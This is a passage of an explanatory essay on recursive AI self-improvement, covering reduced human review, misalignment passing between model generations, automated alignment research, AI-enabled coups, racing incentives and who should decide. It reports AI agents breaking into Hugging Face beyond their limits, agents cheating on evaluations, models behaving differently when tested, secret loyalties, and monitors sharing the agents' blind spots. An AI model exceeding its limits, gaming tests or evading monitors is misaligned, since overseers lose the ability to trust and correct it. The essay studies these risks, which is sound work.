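4. People keep the authority to approve each step but no longer understand what they are approving. There are early signs of this, and the rest is argument.
5. The resulting systems act against people's interests, and nobody can stop or correct them. This is conjecture.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures on the first step. At OpenAI's research organisation, agents put in 5.7 workdays for every day of human work. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of them, which is one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and at most about one in a million overall.

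People read only one in a million transcripts, which is less alarming than it sounds because most are routine. It matters more that they read only one in 2,000 of the cases that already looked suspicious. AI also filters and summarises those cases before people read the 50, so people might never see a fault that the monitors share with the agents.

People still make the decisions with the largest consequences, such as whether to start an expensive training run or release a model, but they are slow. According to Anthropic, Claude spends around 80% of its working sessions waiting for human input, so without the waits the sessions would take about a fifth as long. Each further approval that a company hands to AI therefore speeds up the work considerably.

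### How a flaw could pass from one model to the next

Older models write training material for newer ones and grade their answers. If a grader scores confident-sounding answers slightly too high, the next model learns to sound confident, and it may reward confidence even more strongly when it becomes the grader. This can happen without any bad intent, but a model with a hidden aim could also influence its successor deliberately. Pistillo and colleagues call the result a "misalignment cycle", in which each model inherits the previous one's misalignment and is more capable of acting on it.

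*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) shows how this can happen by accident. In self-distillation, a model answers with some extra context, such as feedback or an instruction, and is then trained to give similar answers without that context. The researchers started with a model that refused harmful requests and repeated this process, using each new model as the teacher for the next round. They gave only harmless feedback, yet the model became progressively misaligned over several rounds.

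However, the researchers used a search method to find harmless prompts with this effect, so the result shows that such drift is possible, but not how often it would occur. Companies also add new data and safety training between generations, which may remove a flaw or pass it on.

Whether flaws compound depends on how much each generation enlarges or shrinks the flaws it inherits. A flaw that grows by 20% per generation is about six times as large after ten generations, while one that shrinks by 20% is about a tenth of its original size. The factor by which a flaw changes each generation has the same role for misalignment as $r$ has for the speed of progress, and its threshold is also 1. The self-distillation experiment shows that this factor can be above 1 in at least one setting, but doesn't estimate it for a frontier developer's whole pipeline.

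Standard alignment tests may not catch a growing flaw early. They recently failed to distinguish released models from models that researchers had deliberately misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus". Models are also getting better at recognising tests and may behave differently in them, so a good result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

### Less time to review each generation

Suppose each generation of models takes six months at today's pace, and a company spends a quarter of that time, about 45 days, testing the new model and reviewing its development. If the rest of the work speeds up, the company can shorten the review in proportion, or it can keep the 45 days and accept slower progress.

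| Speed of the rest of the work | Cycle if review shrinks too | Time left for review | Pace of progress if review stays at 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 180 days | 45 days | 1 |
| 2 times | 90 days | 23 days | 1.6 times |
| 4 times | 45 days | 11 days | 2.3 times |
| 10 times | 18 days | 4.5 days | 3.1 times |

The last row uses the pace from Chan and colleagues' calculation, in which a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks. Reviewers would have four and a half days to review a model that differs from its predecessor as much as today's models differ from theirs. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days on one task, so a test for them might not finish in time. Keeping the full review would reduce the pace of progress by about two-thirds.

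Training runs may be too long for cycles this short. They can now take three months or more, so an 18-day cycle would require much more efficient training or a way to keep improving one model after its main run. If neither works, reviewers will have more time, although each new model may differ more from the last.

Reviewers also have to understand the work, which gets harder once they stop doing it themselves. One company has already reported that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". In September 2026, according to Mint, OpenAI warned that careless RSI could leave people "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand".

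Conitzer compares the problem to a bail hearing. The judge makes the final decision, but an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk", and Conitzer wonders whether the judge will ever go against the system. If experienced judges defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar job, people will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that vouches for an even more capable one.

What would happen next is the least certain part. Conitzer describes three levels of AI that people seem to have in mind. At the lowest, AI resembles today's systems but is far better at tasks such as hacking and proving theorems. At the next, it acts in the physical world by itself, perhaps by running factories that build robots, but people can still follow its reasoning. At the highest, people can no longer understand what it is doing, even if it tries to explain. Chan and colleagues say the outcomes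 could include human extinction. In the incidents of 2026, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, AI systems acted outside their assigned limits, but people were able to contain them.

### AI that does alignment research

One reply is that AI can also speed up the search for ways to align it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, 2026) tested this on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals).

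For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate evaluator scored the results on three to five tests, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the small model's general abilities.

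The score on each test was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. The evaluator combined these shares with a geometric mean. For example, if a method closed 80% of the gap on one test and 5% on another, its score was

$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.05} = 0.2$$

The ordinary average would be 42.5%. The geometric mean falls to zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by training a model for only one test.

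For all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved performance on a test they had never seen, and methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of seven problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

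The experiment closest to a self-improvement loop used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set brought the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

This is strong evidence that AI can help repair failures that people know how to measure. But an agent has no target to optimize for when a failure is so new or rare that nobody has written a test for it. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because failures that appear only after days of work take much longer to study.

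### AI that checks itself

In the same study, a monitor had to approve the agents' code, and a reviewer later confirmed suspected cases of cheating. The cheating rate was 2.4%, and most cases were agents rerunning the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. But the agents, the monitor and the reviewer all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. If that model has a blind spot, all three share it, and the 2.4% leaves out any cheating that falls within it.

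Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues think this kind of problem could make the whole plan fail. Their 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, considers a chain of agents in which each agent helps people gather evidence that the next is not scheming (secretly pursuing an aim of its own). They argue that the chain can fail even if the agents doing the research are honest.

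Researchers can't directly check much of their work on alignment. Nobody can safely give a superhuman AI the chance to cause a disaster and see whether it does, so researchers have to judge what milder tests imply, and such judgments are often wrong. If an AI is trained to produce research that human reviewers approve of, the training won't correct the errors those reviewers miss. In other sciences, later results expose earlier mistakes, but in alignment research that might happen only after a company has deployed a misaligned system.

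Another reason is that evidence from copies of one model is less varied than it looks. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest the next model is safe but share an unnoticed assumption. To see how much this matters, suppose that a model has a 50% chance of scheming. Each of ten tests catches a scheming model half the time and never accuses an honest one. If the tests are independent and the model passes them all, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared mistake makes all ten tests useless, so that every model passes. The chance of scheming is then

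$$\frac{0.2 + 0.8 \times 2^{-10}}{1 + 0.2 + 0.8 \times 2^{-10}} \approx 0.17$$

A hundred more tests with the same weakness would barely change this figure. So more research labour helps much less than it seems to, unless some of it uses different methods or comes from systems with different training.

Conitzer objects that fully automated alignment research is close to a contradiction. Building the AI that takes over the research would be people's last contribution to alignment, so they would have to get it right. He thinks relying on fully automated research would be a "Hail Mary", though better than nothing if a loop is going to start anyway.

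Chen and colleagues do not really disagree, since they cite Bowkis and colleagues when they describe the limits of their results. The argument for loss of control depends mostly on failures that nobody can measure yet, and their study does not refute that part of the argument.

### Seizure of power by people

The other route doesn't require alignment to fail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators depend on other people. A coup fails if too many soldiers refuse to follow orders, too many officials refuse to carry out policies, or too much of the population refuses to work. AI could remove this check by doing their jobs.

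In the simplest case, a head of state or military commander openly replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader. No army can run this way today, so this is conjecture about future systems, but it is well documented that people's refusal to obey orders has mattered in the past.

Another mechanism is secret loyalty, in which a model appears to serve its users while working for someone else. The head of an AI company, or a few people with access to training, could build this into a model. If that model helped to develop its successors, it could pass the loyalty on until one of them was working inside an army or a government. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy paper on tampering with government AI, calls a secret loyalty "sophisticated" if it makes a model pursue an attacker's interests across many situations without waiting for a trigger. Current models are not yet capable of this,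 but AI already has the access it would need, since more than 60% of US federal employees use it daily.

The last mechanism is exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading people or breaking into computers. Companies already use models internally before releasing them, so a few people have access to better systems than the public does. The claim that this advantage could become large enough for them to overthrow a government is conjecture.

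Suppose two companies follow the same path, one three months behind the other. At today's pace, the leader is three months of progress ahead. If both go through an intelligence explosion that makes progress ten times as fast, the leader makes two and a half years of progress at today's pace before the other company's explosion begins. Its lead in capability is then ten times as large, but its rival is still only three months behind. To turn that lead into lasting power, the leader would have to use those months to do something its rival could not undo, or to stop the rival from following.

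States face the same problem. According to Chan and colleagues, a country could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who expect this might threaten or take pre-emptive action. A lead could therefore make war more likely even if nobody means to abuse it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards against each mechanism. Developers should set and enforce rules against using AI for a coup, have their models audited for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. *AI Integrity* also proposes research programmes on detecting tampered models, and a centre where developers and security agencies can share information about threats.

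Sharing capable systems would weaken any one group's advantage, but it would also give more people access to dangerous abilities. Audits avoid this problem, but they depend on tests. A secret loyalty that someone deliberately built in is as hard to find as an accidental flaw, and the two may look the same from the outside.

### If progress is slow

Exclusive access is the part of the coup argument that depends most on a fast intelligence explosion. If progress is slow, a three-month lead stays small, and rivals can copy or match what the leader does. Chan and colleagues note that this diffusion could preserve checks on power.

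AI could replace soldiers and officials once it was good enough at their jobs and the law let one person command it, even without an intelligence explosion. Slow progress would give parliaments and courts time to prevent this, but they might also accept each small replacement until too few people were left to refuse orders. The risk of someone making an AI secretly loyal to them depends more on how much of the research AI does than on how fast the research goes. A plotter has to hide the plan from many colleagues when hundreds of people work on a model, but there may be very few to hide it from when AI does almost all of the work.

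As Pistillo and colleagues point out, people could also lose control without an intelligence explosion. They could hand their decisions to a misaligned system at any pace. Slow progress would still help considerably, because reviewers would keep their 45 days and flaws would be more likely to show up in models too weak to do great harm. It would help less with questions that people cannot judge well however long they have, and over the years reviewers might lose the skills they need to check the work.

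### When the systems obey

If developers solved alignment completely, AI systems would pursue exactly what those developers intended. That would remove the danger of losing control to the systems, but it would make a coup easier, because someone planning one would no longer have to worry that the AI might refuse, botch the plan or follow some aim of its own.

Spreading control of AI among many companies and governments would make a coup harder, but any of them could still build a system that none of them could control. A failed coup could also lead to this outcome, because plotters who had replaced their human supporters with AI would have nobody left to stop the AI if it turned out to be misaligned.

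An aligned model that refused to help anyone, including its developer, seize power would reduce the danger of a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build in such limits. But developers need to be able to correct a model whose rules are wrong, and anyone who can correct the rule against coups can also delete it. The protection therefore works only if no small group can change the model without others noticing.

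## The argument that private firms should not decide

A few companies decide whether to run a self-improvement loop, how much of it to automate and when to stop. Critics object on four grounds. The companies would keep the gains while the public bore the worst losses. Competition pushes each company to start even if all of them would prefer that none did. Outsiders can't see the loop running, and nobody outside the companies has agreed to the risk.

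One can accept any of these arguments and reject the others. The choice matters because some apply equally to a government that ran the same self-improvement loop, and some would justify only a fine or a disclosure law that left the companies in charge.

### Who gains and who loses

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an $81.3 billion offering that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the company's filing described a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of Claude can help build the next, as a potential competitive advantage. Investors were therefore paying partly for that cycle.

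Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion could start a loop of recursive self-improvement that has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. If the loop also adds $100 billion to the expected value of the company, they should want to start it.

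However, the public would receive some of the gains too. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations. If AI followed that pattern, the shareholders' $100 billion would come with about $4.4 trillion for everyone else, over four times the expected damage.

A company's interests match society's if it bears about the same share of the losses as it keeps of the gains. Here it bears 1.5% of the losses and keeps 2.2% of the gains, which is close. But if the damage were ten times as large, the company's share would fall to 0.15%, and shareholders would still want to start even though the expected damage would be $10 trillion, more than twice all the gains. So this reason is strong for the very worst outcomes and weaker for disasters that a very valuable company could partly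 pay for.

The people who run the companies would also die in an extinction, so they have a reason to be careful that their share price doesn't reflect. This has not been enough to make them stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thinks the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is above 10%. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, he considers the threat from today's models low and worries about superintelligence that emerges from recursive self-improvement.

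Dean Ball fears excessive regulation but accepts much of this argument. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, he writes that markets and liability law often handle catastrophic risks badly, and that such risks are a classic case for deliberate regulation. That is a reason to regulate the companies, but not necessarily to take the decision away from them entirely.

### Why each firm would start

Suppose two firms can each start a self-improvement loop or wait. A firm that starts alone gains 10, and if both start, they gain 5 each. The chance of catastrophe is 20% with one loop running and 30% with two. Each firm loses 20 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it.

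If only one starts, it can expect 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6, while its rival gains nothing and can expect −4. If both start, each can expect 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −1.

| Expected payoff to one firm | Rival starts | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| It starts | −1 | 6 |
| It waits | −4 | 0 |

The firm does better by starting whether its rival starts (−1 rather than −4) or waits (6 rather than 0). The rival reasons the same way, so both start and end up with −1, although they could have had 0 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

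People outside the firms have different interests from the firms, even when both agree on all the numbers. In the example, outsiders face a 30% chance of catastrophe and have no say in the decision. A firm that stopped alone would lower its own payoff from −1 to −4 and the risk to outsiders from 30% to 20%. Managers who answer to shareholders would therefore refuse to stop, even though anyone who represented the outsiders would insist on it. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. In its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he demands that Anthropic stop its drive for self-improvement immediately and push for a law that makes its competitors stop too.

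Some people inside the companies describe their situation similarly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Newsbeast's report of his posts, he thought Anthropic understood the stakes but had become trapped in a race because it believed nobody else would act responsibly. Anthropic argued in its June essay, quoted in The Insider's *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ* (2026), that slowing down would probably be good but could make everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up.

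David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, ridiculed that essay: "you want the government to save us from… you". But wanting this is sensible in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each firm's best choice is to start, yet each would be better off under a rule that stopped both.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks Anthropic is insincere. Mint's *Anthropic warns humans could lose control of AI* quotes his view that the company does not want a pause and will keep using less cautious rivals as a reason to rush ahead. A firm that wants to pause but fears falling behind and a firm that is eager to go ahead would both start recursive self-improvement, so outsiders can't tell them apart by that choice. They could tell from how each firm responded to a binding rule that also covered its rivals, because only the firm that wants to pause would want to accept it.

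### What would break the trap

The result depends on the numbers. If each firm would lose more than 50 in a catastrophe, instead of 20, each would do better to wait, whatever its rival did. If each would lose less than about 17, both firms would be better off starting, and only outsiders would have reason to object.

Conitzer built a simpler game to test whether the Prisoner's Dilemma fits, after some people at an October workshop argued that it didn't. In his version, a player gains 1 by starting a loop, and each loop does expected damage $r$ to both players. (This $r$ is unrelated to the returns to research effort.) If the risks are additive, a lone starter gets $1 - r$, each of two starters gets $1 - 2r$, and a player who waits while the other starts gets $-r$.

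| $r$ | Start alone | Both start | Wait while the other starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | Both start and gain |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −3/4 | Both start and lose |
| 3/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −3/2 | Both wait |
| 3/2, if the risks don't add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Both start or both wait |

The trap exists only when $r$ is between 1/2 and 1. According to Conitzer, most people at the workshop would have put $r$ well above 3/2. If they are right and the risks add up, starting is a mistake even for a selfish firm, and convincing the firms of the danger would be enough to stop them.

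The last row covers a case in which self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, so a second loop adds no risk. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other loses nothing by doing the same, but if neither does, neither wants to be the first. He thinks habit could lead them both to light candles. They used to light tiny ones, and although the shops now sell only huge ones, each still expects the other to carry on. AI companies, used to racing on ordinary models, may likewise expect one another to race on self-improvement.

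In this case, a firm will wait if it is sure enough that its rival will too. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a firm gains most by starting even when it knows its rival will wait, so assurance makes no difference and the firms will wait only if something changes the payoffs.

A regulator could fine any firm that starts. In the first example, any fine above 6 makes waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. With a fine of 4, one firm would still start, because it would net 2 by starting alone. The other would wait, because it would get −5 by starting too and −4 by waiting.

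The firms could also make a deal, but it might not help anyone else. If both firms wait, their combined payoff is zero. If only one starts, their combined payoff is 6 − 4 = 2. They would therefore do best by running one loop jointly and sharing the proceeds. That would end the race, but the public would still face a 20% chance of catastrophe.

Finally, a firm gains by starting first only if its rival is slow to follow. If the firm is alone for a fraction $f$ of the period before its rival starts too, its payoff is roughly $6f - (1-f)$, which is negative if $f$ is below one-seventh. If each firm could quickly see the other start, neither would gain by going first.

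### When more information makes a race worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches the apparently opposite conclusion that racing teams become more dangerous as they learn more about one another. In its model, all teams are already racing and choose only how careful to be. A team with capability $c$ picks a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first, and its AI is safe with probability $s$.

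Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe victory is worth $1 - e$, where $e$ measures how hostile the teams are. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. The highest safety level it can afford, up to a maximum of 1, is

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

If the leading team were any more careful, the other team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking it. With a lead of 0.3 and $e$ at 1, meaning each team considers a rival's victory to be as bad as a disaster, the leader's AI has a 70% chance of causing disaster. With $e$ at 0.5, the chance falls to 40%. Adding more teams can also increase the danger.

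The two results are compatible because they concern different decisions. Firms that can see whether a rival has started have less reason to start first. But once they are racing, a firm that knows exactly how far ahead a rival is can work out how much safety it must give up to win. An outside inspector could therefore do more good by confirming that no firm has started than by publishing how the firms rank.

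### A loop that outsiders can't see

Both kinds of knowledge are currently hard to get. A company automates its research through internal deployment, which means using a model inside the company, often before or without releasing it. Conitzer points out that companies can use better models than the public has to train new ones, with far more computing power and fewer restrictions.

Most outside scrutiny starts when a company releases a model and customers, independent researchers and journalists can try it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn that a loss of control or a dangerous concentration of power could begin earlier, before governments know about it.

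SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. But if progress became ten times as fast and each generation of models took 18 days, a company could go through five generations between reports.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best models to themselves. A critic in The American Conservative calls this a familiar monopoly strategy, in which a company shuts out competitors and tightly restricts everyone else while presumably keeping unrestricted access for itself.

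AI companies' secrecy may be better at keeping information from the public than from spies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at the major companies assume China has probably already got into their systems. He said the companies hold back from stronger protection because it would slow them down. This is second-hand testimony, but it is consistent with a race in which a firm that takes precautions alone falls behind.

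Still, some of the loop is visible. Anthropic has published its automation index and let METR's staff examine internal records, though it did so voluntarily and decided what to redact. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also encouraged its competitors to release similar figures. thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism* says that Apollo Research, the group behind *AI Behind Closed Doors*, has since asked for reports to the government on how much of each company's loop AI has taken over. Such reports would largely resolve the complaint about secrecy, but the companies would still make the decisions.

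### Nobody was asked

The argument from consent goes further because it does not depend on the companies being careless, greedy or secretive. On this view, nobody may impose a grave and irreversible risk on people who have not authorized them to do so. Similarly, a surgeon who could have asked for a patient's consent but operated without it has wronged the patient, even if the operation was wise and went perfectly.

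In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper writes that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to have AI do most of the work of developing better AI within a short time, leaving people to read results and reports. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face might have led one to expect plans for more human oversight. If people lost control through an unforeseen accident, the main question would be how to prevent such accidents. Because these companies are choosing to reduce human oversight, one can also ask who gave them the right to make that choice.

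Piper says this "necessarily" means less and less oversight. People will almost certainly check a smaller share of the work, but they need not lose control if they check the right things and can still stop the rest. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, thinks people should stay in control and that AI monitors could help them. thezvi reports that Barak also thinks the current path leads to a quick loss of control. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, denies that the industry has a silent consensus for handing control to AI.

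Others in the industry do expect humans to hand control to AI. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the large companies. He did not want a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and his greatest fear was that everyone might die. Teslo objects that even the optimistic visions leave people little room to determine their own future, an objection that would hold even if alignment worked perfectly.

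The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* treats safety and public consent as separate requirements. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both a broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in", according to Futurism's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon*.

The institute's own polling suggests that the public does not support rapid, unregulated development of advanced AI. Only 5% of Americans favoured it, and about 64% thought nobody should build superintelligence until someone had shown it to be safe or controllable. The pollster was campaigning for a ban, so the wording deserves some suspicion. But a Pew Research Center survey, cited in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), also found little enthusiasm. Only 16% of Americans expected AI to be good for society,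 40% expected it to be bad, and most of the rest expected it to be equally good and bad.

The argument from consent faces serious objections. Nobody held a vote on the printing press or the car, and a society that required permission for every risky invention would have few of them. Supporters of the argument can reply that hardly any earlier inventors thought their work had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. That reply depends on the size of the risk, so the argument from consent needs at least some of the evidence on danger, and a vote on every small technical improvement, such as a faster kernel, would be hard to justify.

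Waiting also harms people who never agreed to it. If a loop would have produced a cure for a disease, people will die of that disease during the delay. Defenders of the argument have to say either that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it or that a delay is easier to reverse than a catastrophe. The point about reversibility is more persuasive for humanity as a whole than for someone who is already ill.

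Elected governments could forbid automated AI research and have mostly left it alone, which could be read as public consent. But silence is weak evidence of consent when people don't know what they would be objecting to. Secrecy therefore matters to the argument from consent, since voters can't authorise a programme if they learn its extent only when a company chooses to disclose it.

Eight billion people could never all agree, so requiring unanimous consent would amount to a permanent ban. The argument is more plausible as a demand that some body accountable to the people at risk make the decision. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026) recalls that the passengers on the hijacked plane voted before trying to retake it. The essay calls for American voters and their representatives to take power from the companies in the same spirit.

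### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a broad coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence text organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

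Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement, as did Aguirre. In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Tegmark contrasts Anthropic's public warnings with its private boasts to investors about its "competitive advantage". In its announcement, the institute says the signatories called to "curb Anthropic's political influence", but the published statement does not contain those words.

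The signatories are an unusually mixed group. They include Nate Soares, who wants nobody to build superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Marcus also signed, as did three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, two Nobel laureates and Igor Babuschkin, who runs his own AI company. In Constantin (2026), *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but recognise the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good.

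So the signatories can't all share one view of the risk. Verdon presumably does not object to self-improving AI as such. But they can all object to one company's attempt to control it, and to the gap they see between the company's words and its conduct. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that people distrust concentrated power than that experts expect an intelligence explosion.

The focus on one company fits poorly with the argument from competition. If every firm's best choice is to start, Anthropic's decision to race reveals little about its character, and punishing it alone would mostly help its rivals. The introduction to the statement mentions those rivals and says it focuses on Anthropic because only Anthropic portrays itself as a safety company. That reason supports a charge of hypocrisy but doesn't show that Anthropic is more dangerous than the others. The signatories also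 don't say who should decide instead.

Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked for comment, but it had answered a similar charge from Coxon in September. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's benefits and risks. If true, this is a good answer to people who call the company careless or dishonest, but it does not address the argument from consent, which grants that the company may be careful and honest.

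### Critics who expect no explosion

Many critics of the AI companies consider an intelligence explosion unlikely or a distraction, and base their case on ordinary corporate power. In an interview with Salon, the writer Cory Doctorow treats AI mostly as a labour issue. He contrasts a person assisted by a machine with a "reverse centaur", a worker directed by one, such as a courier on poverty wages whose day is controlled by an algorithm. Here too the company keeps the gains while other people bear the losses, in this case low pay and lost jobs.

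In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says that Anthropic has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm from current systems. Criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes, and someone recently used it to steal data from the Mexican government.

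The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* makes this complaint more sharply. It calls superintelligent AI the ultimate "accountability sink" because the more people talk about what AI might decide to do, the less they talk about what its makers are choosing to do now. Apocalyptic warnings also help companies raise money. This is a fair criticism of some writing about runaway machines, but it fits Piper's essay poorly because she writes about a choice that named companies are making.

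Cal Newport, a computer scientist who has often criticised hype about AI, attacks the companies without assuming that their fears are justified. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, he writes that employees publicly say they believe they are building a weapon of mass destruction, and have no interest in stopping. They are either knowingly endangering everyone or, if they don't believe their own claim, frightening people for no good reason. An employee could answer that someone else would build it anyway, and more carelessly, which is the same reasoning that traps competing firms.

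These critics and the people who fear an intelligence explosion can support many of the same laws, such as rules on disclosure and liability. They disagree about a law aimed only at self-improvement, which the critics think would address an imaginary danger and do nothing about present harms.

### Which grounds also count against governments

| Ground | Against a private firm | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
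| Others bear the losses | Strong for the worst outcomes, since shareholders' losses are limited | Weaker at home if voters can remove the government, but strong for people abroad |
| Competition | Strong if the firm has rivals | Equally strong if the state has rivals |
| Secrecy | Strong while disclosure is voluntary | Probably stronger for a military project |
| No consent | Strong | Weaker for the citizens of a democracy, but just as strong for everyone else |

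Competition is the weakest reason to object to private firms in particular, because Conitzer's players can be countries as easily as companies. Two American firms share a government that could fine them both, while the United States and China have no authority above them and would have to rely on inspection and threats to restrain each other. Taken alone, the argument from competition would also favour merging all the laboratories into a monopoly, which is the concentration of power that the other critics fear.

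Lack of consent is a clearer objection to private firms, because shareholders appoint the directors and almost nobody else has a say. But an American election could provide at most the consent of Americans, who are about 4% of the people at risk, and an unelected government would not have even that.

Giving the decision to a state is also dangerous. In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the author, who works on AI safety, accepts that the risks are real but notes that people have often used threats, including real ones such as the many Soviet spies, to take away others' freedoms. A government that took over the self-improvement loop in the name of safety would have an army as well as the exclusive access that makes a company dangerous.

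## The companies' case for leading the work themselves

The people who run the leading AI companies agree with their critics about much of the danger, but they conclude that their own companies should keep leading the work and take specific steps to restrain themselves.

### If someone will build it anyway

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that one company's refusal to build powerful AI would not prevent it, because many companies and states can build it, but that a company can still change how it is built. He says that whether criminals can use a model to make a weapon depends on its developer's safeguards, and that whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei thinks the right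 choices can make these risks very small, so he wants careful people to be among those building powerful AI.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out that it wasn't. The gap is serious because standard alignment tests can miss even deliberate misalignment. Every competitor can also use Amodei's reasoning, which keeps them all racing.

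### The Race to the Top

Amodei also argues that a careful company makes its rivals more responsible, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, shows that a company can do so and still compete, and relies on market pressure to spread it. Hiring is his main example. When people join Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

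This is one executive's recollection, and Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices anyway. Better evidence came in the autumn of 2026. Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same at OpenAI. In November, OpenAI published a closely guarded record of how its models had improved. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's own record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

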